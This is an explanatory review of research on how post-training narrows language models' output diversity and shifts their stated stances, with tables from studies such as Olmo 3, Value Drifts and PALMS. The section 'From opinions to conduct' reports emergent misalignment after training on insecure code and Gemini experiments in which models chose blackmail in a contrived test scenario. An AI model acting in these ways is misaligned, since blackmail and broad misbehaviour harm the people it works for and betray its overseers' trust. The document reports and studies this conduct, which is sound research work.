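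The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. On a test of predicting what a program will output, the Instruct line lost 9 points of diversity at instruction tuning and 63 at DPO. On school mathematics, DPO raised its diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then removed 37. Karouzos and colleagues describe the Think line's larger loss at instruction tuning as uniform across all 15 tasks, but in their figures the Instruct model was less varied than the Think model at that stage on WildBench (difficult requests from real users) and IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements).

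Word counts gave nearly the opposite result. On story prompts, the Think line's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models express much the same content in varied language. Part of the rise may also be because base models often repeat themselves within a response and tuned models do so less.

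The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's diversity, which shows that reinforcement learning does not have to narrow a model much. The model trained with rewards for following instructions kept 99% on average, while the original version trained with rewards for working code kept 88%. But the RL-Zero models also gained less from training, solving between 50% and 61% of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the Think model and 80% for the Instruct model. On story prompts, GPT-4.1 mini preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. None of the rewards concerned stories, so there was little reason for their quality or variety to change.

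### Contested questions

Variety matters more on contested topics, where reasonable people disagree, than in solutions to school mathematics. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on such topics using prompts from PRISM, a dataset built to study how people's preferences for model behaviour differ. Embedding diversity in the Think line fell by 78%, from 0.408 to 0.091, and nearly all of the fall came during instruction tuning.

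They attribute this to the two teachers, whose responses could not cover the range of perspectives that contested questions need. However, the Instruct line drew on more sources and also ended 78% below the base model. It lost 65 points by the end of instruction tuning and most of the rest at DPO. The Think line also lost variety on other kinds of tasks, with drops of 79% on a test of common misconceptions and 80% on one-sentence news summaries, where few people would see competing perspectives.

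The two lines differ on the test for contradictions. The base model scored 1.09 on PRISM, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95. By this measure, the Think model still contradicted itself about as often as the base model did, even though its responses had become very similar in their embeddings. It may have still presented different positions, or it may have been incoherent, and Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell which. None of their measures identifies which views disappeared, and a model could give sixteen differently worded defences of one position. Whether demonstrations shift a model's opinions is a separate question from how varied its responses are.

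### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some loss of variety is desirable, because when answers to an arithmetic problem differ, most of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 responses and once over only the correct ones. A drop in diversity among the correct responses is real narrowing, and the rest of the drop reflects the removal of errors.

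The table gives their results for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column is the fall among correct responses divided by the fall among all responses.

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Competition algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
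| Competition geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| Instructions with checkable requirements | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |

Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat lower shares in their own summary: 57% to 64% for mathematics, 83% for checkable instructions and less than 10% for HumanEval. Their figure for MBPP is 38%, which is hard to reconcile with the distances they report. The ordering is still clear at the extremes. Training mostly removed failed programs on HumanEval, while it made acceptable responses more alike on checkable instructions.

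The method has a weakness that probably affects HumanEval most. A prompt counts towards the second measurement only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. The base model rarely wrote a working HumanEval program, so its correct responses come from a small set of presumably easy problems. The tuned model's correct responses cover many more problems, so the two models' figures are based on different sets.

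The narrowing among correct answers also makes voting less useful. Voting, which means sampling many answers and taking the most common one, can improve accuracy. With 16 answers, it raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics from 56.0% to 80.4%, but added only 0.4 points for the Think model. Much of this difference comes from the Think model's high starting accuracy, but the similarity of its answers also matters. On competition algebra, one of the RL-Zero models and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both got about 49% right at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse, and voting added 15 points to its accuracy, compared with 7 for the Think model.

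Voting also fails when a model repeats the same mistake across its answers. On the test of common misconceptions, the majority answer was less accurate than a single answer for every model, with or without instruction tuning.

### How far the Olmo 3 result reaches

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply a model loses variety, but perhaps not how much variety remains at the end. The claim about timing and sharpness is better supported, since the same sequence of methods produced very different losses at each stage. However, the Think and Instruct demonstrations differed in number of teachers, subject matter and format, and only the Think set included long reasoning. Nobody has varied the number of teachers while keeping everything else fixed, so the advice to use more teachers remains a reasonable guess.

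The claim that the two lines reach a common end point is weaker. Both build on the Think model after instruction tuning, and their preference data used the same pool of prompts, so they may have ended up with similar diversity because they had so much training in common.

All 13 models also belong to one family and are the same size. Other models wrote most of the demonstrations, and demonstrations from a large team of human writers might have produced a different result. The temperature of 0.6 reduced the base model's variety only modestly. Its embedding diversity was 11% lower on average than at 1.0 with the other sampling setting its developers recommend. The researchers did not run the tuned models at a higher temperature.

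### Studies of other models

The OLMo 2 results also put the largest fall at instruction tuning, using a measure that works quite differently. Khoriaty and colleagues had a separate base model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, read the responses to a prompt one after another. If the responses resemble each other, the earlier ones help this model predict the last one. If they have little in common, the last response remains surprising. The score is

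D = C · a

where a is the average number of bits of surprise per byte of the last response, given all the others. C lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the individual responses are implausible. Without C, random letters would count as extremely diverse.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 generated ten responses per prompt at temperature 1 at each training stage. The responses were cut to equal length, and the scores were averaged over random orderings. There were two sets of prompts, one of general requests and one of requests with many good answers.

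| Stage | General requests (150 prompts) | Requests with many good answers (39 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

In OLMo 2, instruction tuning accounts for 76% of the total fall in variety on general requests and 63% on requests with many good answers. DPO accounts for most of the rest. Olmo 3 also lost the most variety at the demonstration stage, but a shared ancestor, which OLMo 2 did not have, complicates the comparison between its stages.

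The comparison is imperfect because the base model received bare prompts, while the later models received them in their chat template, which can itself make responses less varied. The score also depends on the model used to compute it. In one of the researchers' artificial tests with Qwen2.5, scrambled text built on a few templates scored higher than coherent text with a few distinct themes. On human-written sets, the score was less accurate than embeddings. But Khoriaty and colleagues found the same general loss of variety with embeddings and with word counts, so that finding doesn't depend on the new score.

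Earlier research paid more attention to what happens after the demonstration stage. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF made responses less varied than instruction tuning alone did, both among responses to one prompt and across prompts. A model could keep the first kind of variety while losing the second, for example by writing several different poems about any subject but always in the same few forms.

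O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) traced the loss of variety in creative tasks to the stage that optimises a reward, in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Karouzos and colleagues also cite studies that attribute the loss in story writing to DPO and the loss in mathematical reasoning to instruction tuning. These studies used different models, tasks and data, so they do not directly contradict each other. A model trained on varied demonstrations can still have much of its variety when preference tuning begins, as the Instruct line did on several tasks, and then lose it during that stage.

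Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared models with people to find out whether a model could stand in for a group of human subjects who each think differently. Random variation in answers isn't enough for this. If everyone in a group names a different colour each time they hear the word "fame", the group will give many answers without its members holding different views.

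In an earlier experiment, people twice chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. One person's two choices for a word were closer together than choices by different people, which is a sign of real differences between individuals. Murthy and colleagues measured the gap between the within-person and between-person distances, which averaged 15.82 for humans. They then asked models for two colours per word for each of 150 simulated subjects, and no model's gap came near the human figure.

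The second test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the answers to estimate the probability that respondents held more than one concept of each item. For human subjects, this probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Most language models scored far lower, and most showed no increase from animals to politicians.

Murthy and colleagues compared ten 7-billion-parameter models in pairs. In most pairs, one model had only instruction tuning and the other also had preference tuning. The preference-tuned models were generally less diverse. The estimated difference was 0.495 on the colour test, which is small compared with the human score of 15.82, and about 8 percentage points on the similarity test. The Gemma pair was a partial exception on both tests.

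This is evidence of a further loss after the demonstration stage, but the pairs don't cleanly isolate the effect of later training. In some pairs, the two models shared a base model but neither was a further-trained version of the other. The only pair that included an untuned base model, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, dropped out of both comparisons because the base model gave too many invalid answers. The experiment therefore cannot show how much variety instruction tuning had already removed. Since even the instruction-tuned models were mostly much less varied than humans, preference tuning explains only part of the gap between models and people.

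### Similarity between different models

All these measures compare responses from a single model. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models, across many families and sizes, also give very similar responses to open-ended requests. They argue that asking several assistants therefore often fails to give a user more variety.

Outputs can be similar within each model but differ between models. Suppose each of ten assistants always suggests a single name when asked to name a café. If the owners of ten new cafés in a town each ask a different assistant, they could get ten different names or all get the same one, even though no assistant varies its answer in either case.

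Assistants from different developers could become similar at the demonstration stage, since developers may use the same teacher models or write similar guidelines. Shared pretraining text and similar preference data could also make them similar. Measuring the similarity of finished assistants doesn't separate these causes.

### Is the loss overstated?

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted variety only among high-quality responses. By this measure, preference-tuned models kept more diversity than their raw scores suggested. For example, a base model may produce sixteen very different responses of which two are usable, while a tuned model may produce sixteen similar ones that are all usable. The tuned model may be better for a user who wants several good options.

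This argument is strong where people agree on what counts as good, as with working code. It is harder to apply to stories or advice, because the judge of quality may share the preferences that narrowed the model's range of responses. For example, a judge who marks down every response that begins with a question will treat clarifying questions as low-quality variety.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, object that many studies ignore length. Tuned models tend to write longer responses, and several common measures give longer texts lower diversity scores. Cheng and colleagues compare the set of possible responses to a tree, in which every token opens new branches. The tree's width is the effective number of tokens that could come next, and its depth is the length of the response. They propose a measure of the whole tree,

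CE = H(N, Y | X)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, X is the prompt, N is the length of the response and Y is its text. The effective number of complete responses is exp(CE).

A model with fewer choices at each step can still have more possible responses if it writes longer ones. Suppose a base model writes 10 tokens with 8 equally likely choices at each step, while a tuned model writes 30 tokens with only 3. The base model can produce 8¹⁰, or about 1 billion, responses, and the tuned model can produce 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion. The tuned model's responses may not contain different ideas, though, since they could all recommend the same holiday.

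Cheng and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task from the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The tasks were mathematics, programming, sentence completion and stories. The effective number of choices per step fell after tuning in all 12 comparisons, for example from 8.24 to 3.07 for Llama's stories. It fell by only about 6% for Qwen3 in mathematics, where the base version already had few choices. Total entropy also fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons. On stories, it rose by 29% for Gemma and was roughly unchanged for Qwen3, because longer responses offset the reduction in choices per step.

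Longer responses from the base models usually had less uncertainty per token, which can indicate repetition. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, tuning made the relationship between length and uncertainty more positive, so the extra length of the tuned models' responses was less likely to be filler.

Cheng and colleagues modelled how embedding diversity, D, varies with uncertainty per token, correcting for length, task, prompt and model family. An increase of one standard deviation in uncertainty per token raised log(D/(1 − D)) by 0.688 for base models and by 2.011 for tuned models. The ratio D/(1 − D) therefore about doubled for base models and rose more than sevenfold for tuned models. They conclude that tuned models turn uncertainty about tokens into differences in meaning more efficiently. For example, the likely next tokens in a tuned model might lead to different plans, whereas those in a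 base model might be synonyms.

The finding is compatible with a large overall loss. Because the relationship is steeper in tuned models, their variety of meaning also falls faster as they become more certain about the next token. Tuned models were more certain in every comparison, and the analysis gave them a lower baseline of semantic diversity at the same uncertainty and length. Their remaining variety may be more useful than a base model's, but this does not mean that they offer more distinct answers. Cheng and colleagues compared base models with finished assistants, so they cannot say whether demonstrations or later training produced the change.

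### Can users get the variety back?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference, when someone is using the finished model, cannot solve the problem alone. Their evidence comes from one change: they made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to test whether the reasoning format was reducing variety. They report that diversity increased slightly on stories and checkable instructions but did not recover on any other task.

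The detailed results are less uniform. Diversity did recover on summaries, substantially in two cases. The table compares the finished Think model with and without its reasoning.

| Task | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
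| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |

Some of this recovered variety was probably worthless. When the Think model used reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini chose its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles over the reference summaries 98% of the time. Without reasoning, the rate fell to 50%, about the same as the base model's. On Reddit posts, it fell from 38% to 13%, below the base model's. Switching off the reasoning seems to have brought back some of the base model's faults along with its variety. It had very little effect on contested questions, where variety matters more.

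Other changes at inference also have some effect. Yun and colleagues found that removing the chat template increases variety but makes models somewhat worse at following instructions. Murthy and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 2.0 and added descriptions of a person's race, gender, age, home and occupation to the prompt. They also tried adding unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, with the words in order or scrambled. Changing the prompt had more effect than changing the temperature, but models still failed to reproduce the human pattern, and high temperatures often produced incoherent text. The irrelevant sentences had more effect than the descriptions of people, which suggests that the gains were mostly noise.

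*Verbalized Sampling* (Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains in variety from changing the prompt. The user asks for five jokes in a single response, each with a probability, instead of asking for one joke five times. Software can then pick one according to those probabilities. A model asked for a single joke may produce its most typical one nearly every time, but a request for five makes it continue past the first, with the earlier jokes in its context.

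These results conflict less than they appear to, because Karouzos and colleagues measured independent responses to an ordinary request, while *Verbalized Sampling* changes the request. Suppose training has raised the probability of direct advice from 60% to 98%, leaving 1% each for asking a question first and for starting with family obligations. Sixteen separate attempts will rarely produce more than one or two responses of the other two kinds. A single request for three different approaches could produce all three, because the model can still write them.

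A list alone does not restore the original proportions, however. It gives each of the three approaches equal space, whether the demonstrators had split 60/30/10 or 98/1/1. Stated probabilities are meant to show the proportions, but nothing in ordinary training ensures that they match the base model's probabilities or the shares of people who would give each answer. Prompting may therefore work well for someone who wants ten ideas for a story, and less well for a researcher who wants a model to represent a population. It also helps only when the user or the software asks for alternatives, so someone who asks an ordinary question and reads one reply still gets the assistant's usual answer.

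## Do the demonstrations set the model's opinions and values?

Researchers can learn little from measures of variety about which opinions a model expresses. Some instead ask a model contested questions and calculate its stance distribution, the shares of its responses that are supportive, opposed or neutral. Others test what the model does when it has a chance to cheat or to harm someone. Demonstrations can change both stances and conduct, sometimes with very little data, but later training can change them again. Researchers disagree about how much a stated stance reveals.

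### Eighty answers

Solaiman and Dennison ran an early direct test of this at OpenAI, reported in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021). They chose eight sensitive categories and wrote a position on each. For example, the model should not diagnose illnesses, should treat beauty as subjective, and should stay nonpartisan unless human rights or the law are at stake. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Ten of the questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted categories where GPT-3 had done badly. The other 70 covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy.

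They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on these answers and tested them on 40 new questions, 34 of which had no similar question in the training data. Human raters scored each response from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the chosen position, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows the average ratings for the largest model.

| Category | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
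| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | +1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | +1.36 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 | +1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | +1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | +1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 | +1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | +0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | +0.21 |

The effect was larger in larger models, and the largest model's abilities hardly declined. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the model drew on pretraining text that already expressed similar views, and that the same method could teach almost any position.

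The model also picked up the writer's way of answering. When asked who the most beautiful person is, the original GPT-3 described a healthy old man with grandchildren. After training, it replied that this depends on who you ask, then listed what "some people", "other people" and "still others" believe. The writer had used the same sequence in the demonstration about beauty.

Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to check whether good prose alone would have had this effect. The control models' responses were less toxic than the original models' but more toxic than those of the models trained on the 80 answers. However, the passages were not answers to questions, and base models often fail to answer at all, so the models trained on the 80 answers may have improved partly by learning to give a careful answer. A better control set would have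 contained equally careful answers that took different positions or none.

Very few people decided what counted as an improvement. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a paper on value conflict in GPT-3, argues that the values and experience of the engineers, writers and evaluators are critical in such a procedure. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that their positions reflect a US perspective.

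### How stances move during instruction tuning

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances during training on ordinary datasets not designed to teach values. They started from Llama 3 base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and separately on Alpaca.

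At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions came from the PRISM dataset. One was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model wrote five responses per question at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each response supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Write T for the topic, s for one of the three stances, x for a question and y for a response. The model's score for that stance is

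v(T, s) = average of p(s | x, y, T) over all questions x on the topic and all responses y

Bhatia and colleagues define drift magnitude as the change in this score between two points in training, and drift time as the fraction of training steps the model takes to come close to its highest or lowest score.

On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral score by 38 percentage points. The drift time was 0.09, and the researchers could hardly have detected the change any earlier, because they saved the model only every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised its neutral score by only 1 percentage point and its support score by 15.

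Each dataset leaned the same way as the model trained on it. Among examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Since the base model was the same, the difference between the models must come from the training data. WildChat also has different prompts and more than five times as many examples, so the stances in the responses may not be the only cause.

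It is also unclear how much these changes reflect a change of opinion. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and only 38% were balanced discussions. A model trained on them may have learned to decline the question rather than to weigh both sides. Alpaca's tendency to be supportive whatever the topic looks more like agreeableness than a political outlook, because in many countries immigration and the death penalty draw support from opposing political camps. Bhatia and colleagues connect this tendency to a known bias towards agreeable responses in model-written data.

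### Whether preference tuning changes the stances

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models on two widely used sets of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model; DPO; and SimPO, which resembles DPO but does not compare the model with its starting point. They concluded that preference tuning caused "minimal to no value drift".

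They attribute this to the preference pairs, in most of which the chosen and rejected responses take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. If both responses to a question are equally favourable to immigration, for example, preferring one of them provides no signal to change the model's stance.

Their own figures for UltraFeedback show larger changes than "minimal" suggests.

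| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: neutral | DPO: support | DPO: neutral | SimPO: support | SimPO: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

Support for climate action rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 that Bhatia and colleagues cite as evidence that Alpaca shaped the model's stance on immigration. The neutral score fell in all nine combinations of topic and method. UltraFeedback's ratings reward helpfulness and following instructions, so training on them may have discouraged refusals. If so, preference data can move stances even when few pairs contain a real disagreement.

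To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. In one experiment they marked the supporting responses as better, and in another the opposing ones. The table shows how much the score for the preferred stance changed in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model they had first trained on WildChat.

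| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

DPO on these pairs largely overrode the neutrality the model had learned from WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards but moves it only partway towards others. The results for abortion don't fit this explanation well, since DPO moved the model at least as far towards opposition as towards support.

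PPO changed little here, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. When the researchers weakened the penalty, stances moved further. PPO appears to have moved the Alpaca-trained models a long way, for example by 0.37 towards opposing immigration. However, the paper reports identical magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen versions on every topic, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

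The stances a model learns from demonstrations are therefore not permanent, but they often survive because the usual preference data provides little training signal against them.

### Which groups the models resembled

Earlier research compared finished models with the public. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the options with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. For one question with N options, the similarity between a model and a group is

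A = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of movement that turns one set of shares into the other. Moving the whole of a distribution by one option counts as 1. The researchers averaged A over all questions, and a score of 1 means a perfect match.

The base models' opinions were closest to those of people with low incomes and moderate political views. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to people who were liberal, well-off, highly educated and not religious. Santurkar and colleagues note that this roughly matches what OpenAI reported about InstructGPT's contractors, but they warn that the data behind the tested models was not public. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so tuning does not always produce this shift.

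OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but it was less like either group than the base model davinci was. Davinci scored 0.774 for liberals and 0.773 for conservatives, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.683. The tuned model typically gave more than 0.99 probability to a single option, even on questions that divide people within one party. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to a caricature of liberal opinion.

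A model that answers at random can get the same similarity score as one that always picks a group's favourite answer, which complicates the comparison with base models. Suppose a group splits 50/30/15/5 over four options. If a model always picks the group's favourite, W is 0.30 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.75, and A is 0.75. If a model picks options at random, W and A are also 0.75, although its answers reflect no opinion. The high scores of the base models may therefore partly reflect near-random answers. One of the smallest models, ada, was the closest of the nine to all five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal. When the researchers told the models which group to imitate, all except ada became somewhat more like that group.

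These results cannot show what demonstrations contributed, because the developers had tuned the models with supervised training or reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Value Drifts* shows that demonstrations alone can change a model's stances, but its experiments used different models and data.

### From opinions to conduct

Demonstrations can affect a model's behaviour as well as its opinions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training on insecure code can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this effect from the loss of safety training, which only makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The paper describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, but its cause is still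 disputed.

Other results suggest misalignment from training on a narrow task is less common. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly among DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. The models learned their narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and preserved over 90% of their performance on the task.

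Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success with changes to training. They tried several learning schedules but found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The two results are compatible if a model whose training stops early can do the task but fits the individual examples less closely. Misalignment also varied across test questions. The model's internal activity while reading a question, recorded before the narrow training, helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, so what the model had learned earlier evidently affects where the new demonstrations cause misalignment.

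Small changes to the training data also had a large influence on the emergent misalignment produced in the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). At first, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of response length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again.

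Most developers do not train assistants on deliberately harmful examples, so these experiments show what demonstrations can do rather than what they usually do. A team at Google DeepMind tested an ordinary case in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026). They trained pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's own demonstrations, then compared them with the production versions, which had also been through the later training stages.

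The two kinds of model behaved very similarly in tests that included moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that looked harmful, and a programming task in which the model could cheat instead of writing faster code. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming that it holds for other model families. Each production model had the same pretraining as the version it was compared with, so the result shows that later stages changed these behaviours little, but not how much the demonstrations did on their own. Any demonstrations written by earlier Gemini models could also carry over effects of those models' reinforcement learning.

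In a follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (2026), Google DeepMind trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, with either Olmo's original responses or new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team then put the model in a highly contrived scenario that gave it an opportunity for blackmail. The tendency to blackmail persisted after training on Gemini's responses but not after training on Olmo's.

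The team traced much of this to 540 prompts where one of the two responses involved role-play. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce blackmail, while using Olmo's for these and Gemini's for the rest removed it. Yet deleting the 540 prompts had almost no effect, which suggests that the remaining responses could pass on the same tendency. Blackmail also increased when the team used Gemini's responses for only 89 prompts from a safety dataset, each of which had drawn a refusal from one of the two sources.

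### What a stated stance can show

Critics of studies of model opinions often object that answers to survey questions are unstable and may not predict what a model does. The way researchers ask does matter. Santurkar and colleagues note that developers encourage tuned models not to take sides on contentious issues, yet these models rarely refused the multiple-choice questions (refusal rates were as low as 1% to 2%). But refusals were common in WildChat's open conversations. Models may therefore give opinions when choosing from a list that they would not give in conversation.

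Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with reworded prompts and reordered answer options, and their findings held. They leave open whether the findings apply to ordinary conversation. The models did not have a consistent political identity. The group that text-davinci-003 resembled most overall was its closest match on only 57.5% of topics, and its answers on religion leaned conservative. This mix makes "liberal" a poor summary of the model's answers, but it does not make them meaningless, since people also hold mixed views.

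Bhatia and colleagues let models answer freely instead of using multiple-choice questions. Their classification of the answers also seems reliable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-4o on about 93% of 25,000 responses. Other parts of the method are weaker. One topic is "elections and politics", which is hard to support or oppose. The researchers also limited responses to 256 tokens, so a response that set out both sides first could be cut off before its conclusion and count as neutral.

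The objection is weaker when the answer itself matters. A person who asks an assistant about immigration gets either an argument or a refusal, and the difference matters to them whether or not the model has anything like a belief. The objection is much stronger when someone uses a model's stated opinions to predict how it will act with access to email or money. PALMS, *Value Drifts* and the survey study did not test such conduct, and the Gemini experiments did not measure political stances. Testing stances and conduct in the same models, at several points in training, would show whether they change together.

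Tests of behaviour can also be misleading. Google DeepMind's team thinks Gemini often chooses blackmail in the test because it tends to role-play. If so, the demonstrations taught it to play along with a scenario, and the test may be weak evidence of what it would do in a situation it did not treat as fiction.

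## Does the cultural background of demonstrators show in the model?

Nobody has shown directly that an assistant answers differently because its demonstrators came from a particular country or social group. For this to happen, people of different backgrounds would have to write different responses to the same request, even when following the same guidelines. The model would then have to learn these differences and reproduce them on new requests. Researchers have some evidence about each step, but most of it comes from people who rated texts rather than wrote them. Ratings may not show how people would write, since someone who would never begin a reply with a proverb may still give a high rating to a reply that does.

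Researchers also rarely say what they mean by culture. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined it. Most papers used a stand-in, with 37 of 90 using geographical region, 35 using language and 17 using both. Adilazuarda and colleagues add that the choice of labels follows Western debates about diversity, so researchers often study race but seldom caste. The evidence on demonstrators and raters has the same limits because it mostly compares people by country, race, age, gender, education or politics.

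### Ratings differ between groups

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited a sample of 1,484 people that matched the US population in sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, covers four tasks. In one, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. In another, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails on the same scale. Pei and Jurgens then estimated how much each group's ratings of the same text differed from those of a reference group, holding the other characteristics constant. The table shows some of these differences in points, with brackets around those that were not statistically significant.

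| Group | Compared with | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| White | Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.41 | (+0.06) |
| Aged 60–64 | aged 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Women | men | (−0.02) | −0.04 |
| College degree | high school | (−0.02) | −0.15 |
| Graduate degree | high school | (+0.05) | −0.14 |

These are modest differences on a five-point scale. The education result may matter for assistants because most of InstructGPT's surveyed contractors had a degree. If graduates find the same email less polite than other people do, they might also write more politely than other people think necessary, though this is a guess about writing based on ratings.

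Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the scores an earlier project gave the Reddit comments. White participants' average ratings correlated strongly with those scores (0.66), while Black and Asian participants' averages correlated less strongly (about 0.4). They suggest that White raters probably produced most of the earlier scores.

There is a simpler possible explanation. Each comment had about nine ratings, and in a representative American sample perhaps six of them would come from White people and one from a Black person. An average of six ratings contains less noise than a single rating. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of n ratings is

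R = n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

If the study's agreement score of 0.29 is the reliability of a single rating, the average of six ratings has a reliability of 0.71. Correlations with an outside score grow with the square root of reliability, so the White average should correlate about 1.6 times as strongly as a single Black rating even if both groups had exactly the same opinions. The observed ratio is also about 1.6. The differences in the table do not have this problem, but the comparison with the earlier scores is weak evidence about who produced those scores.

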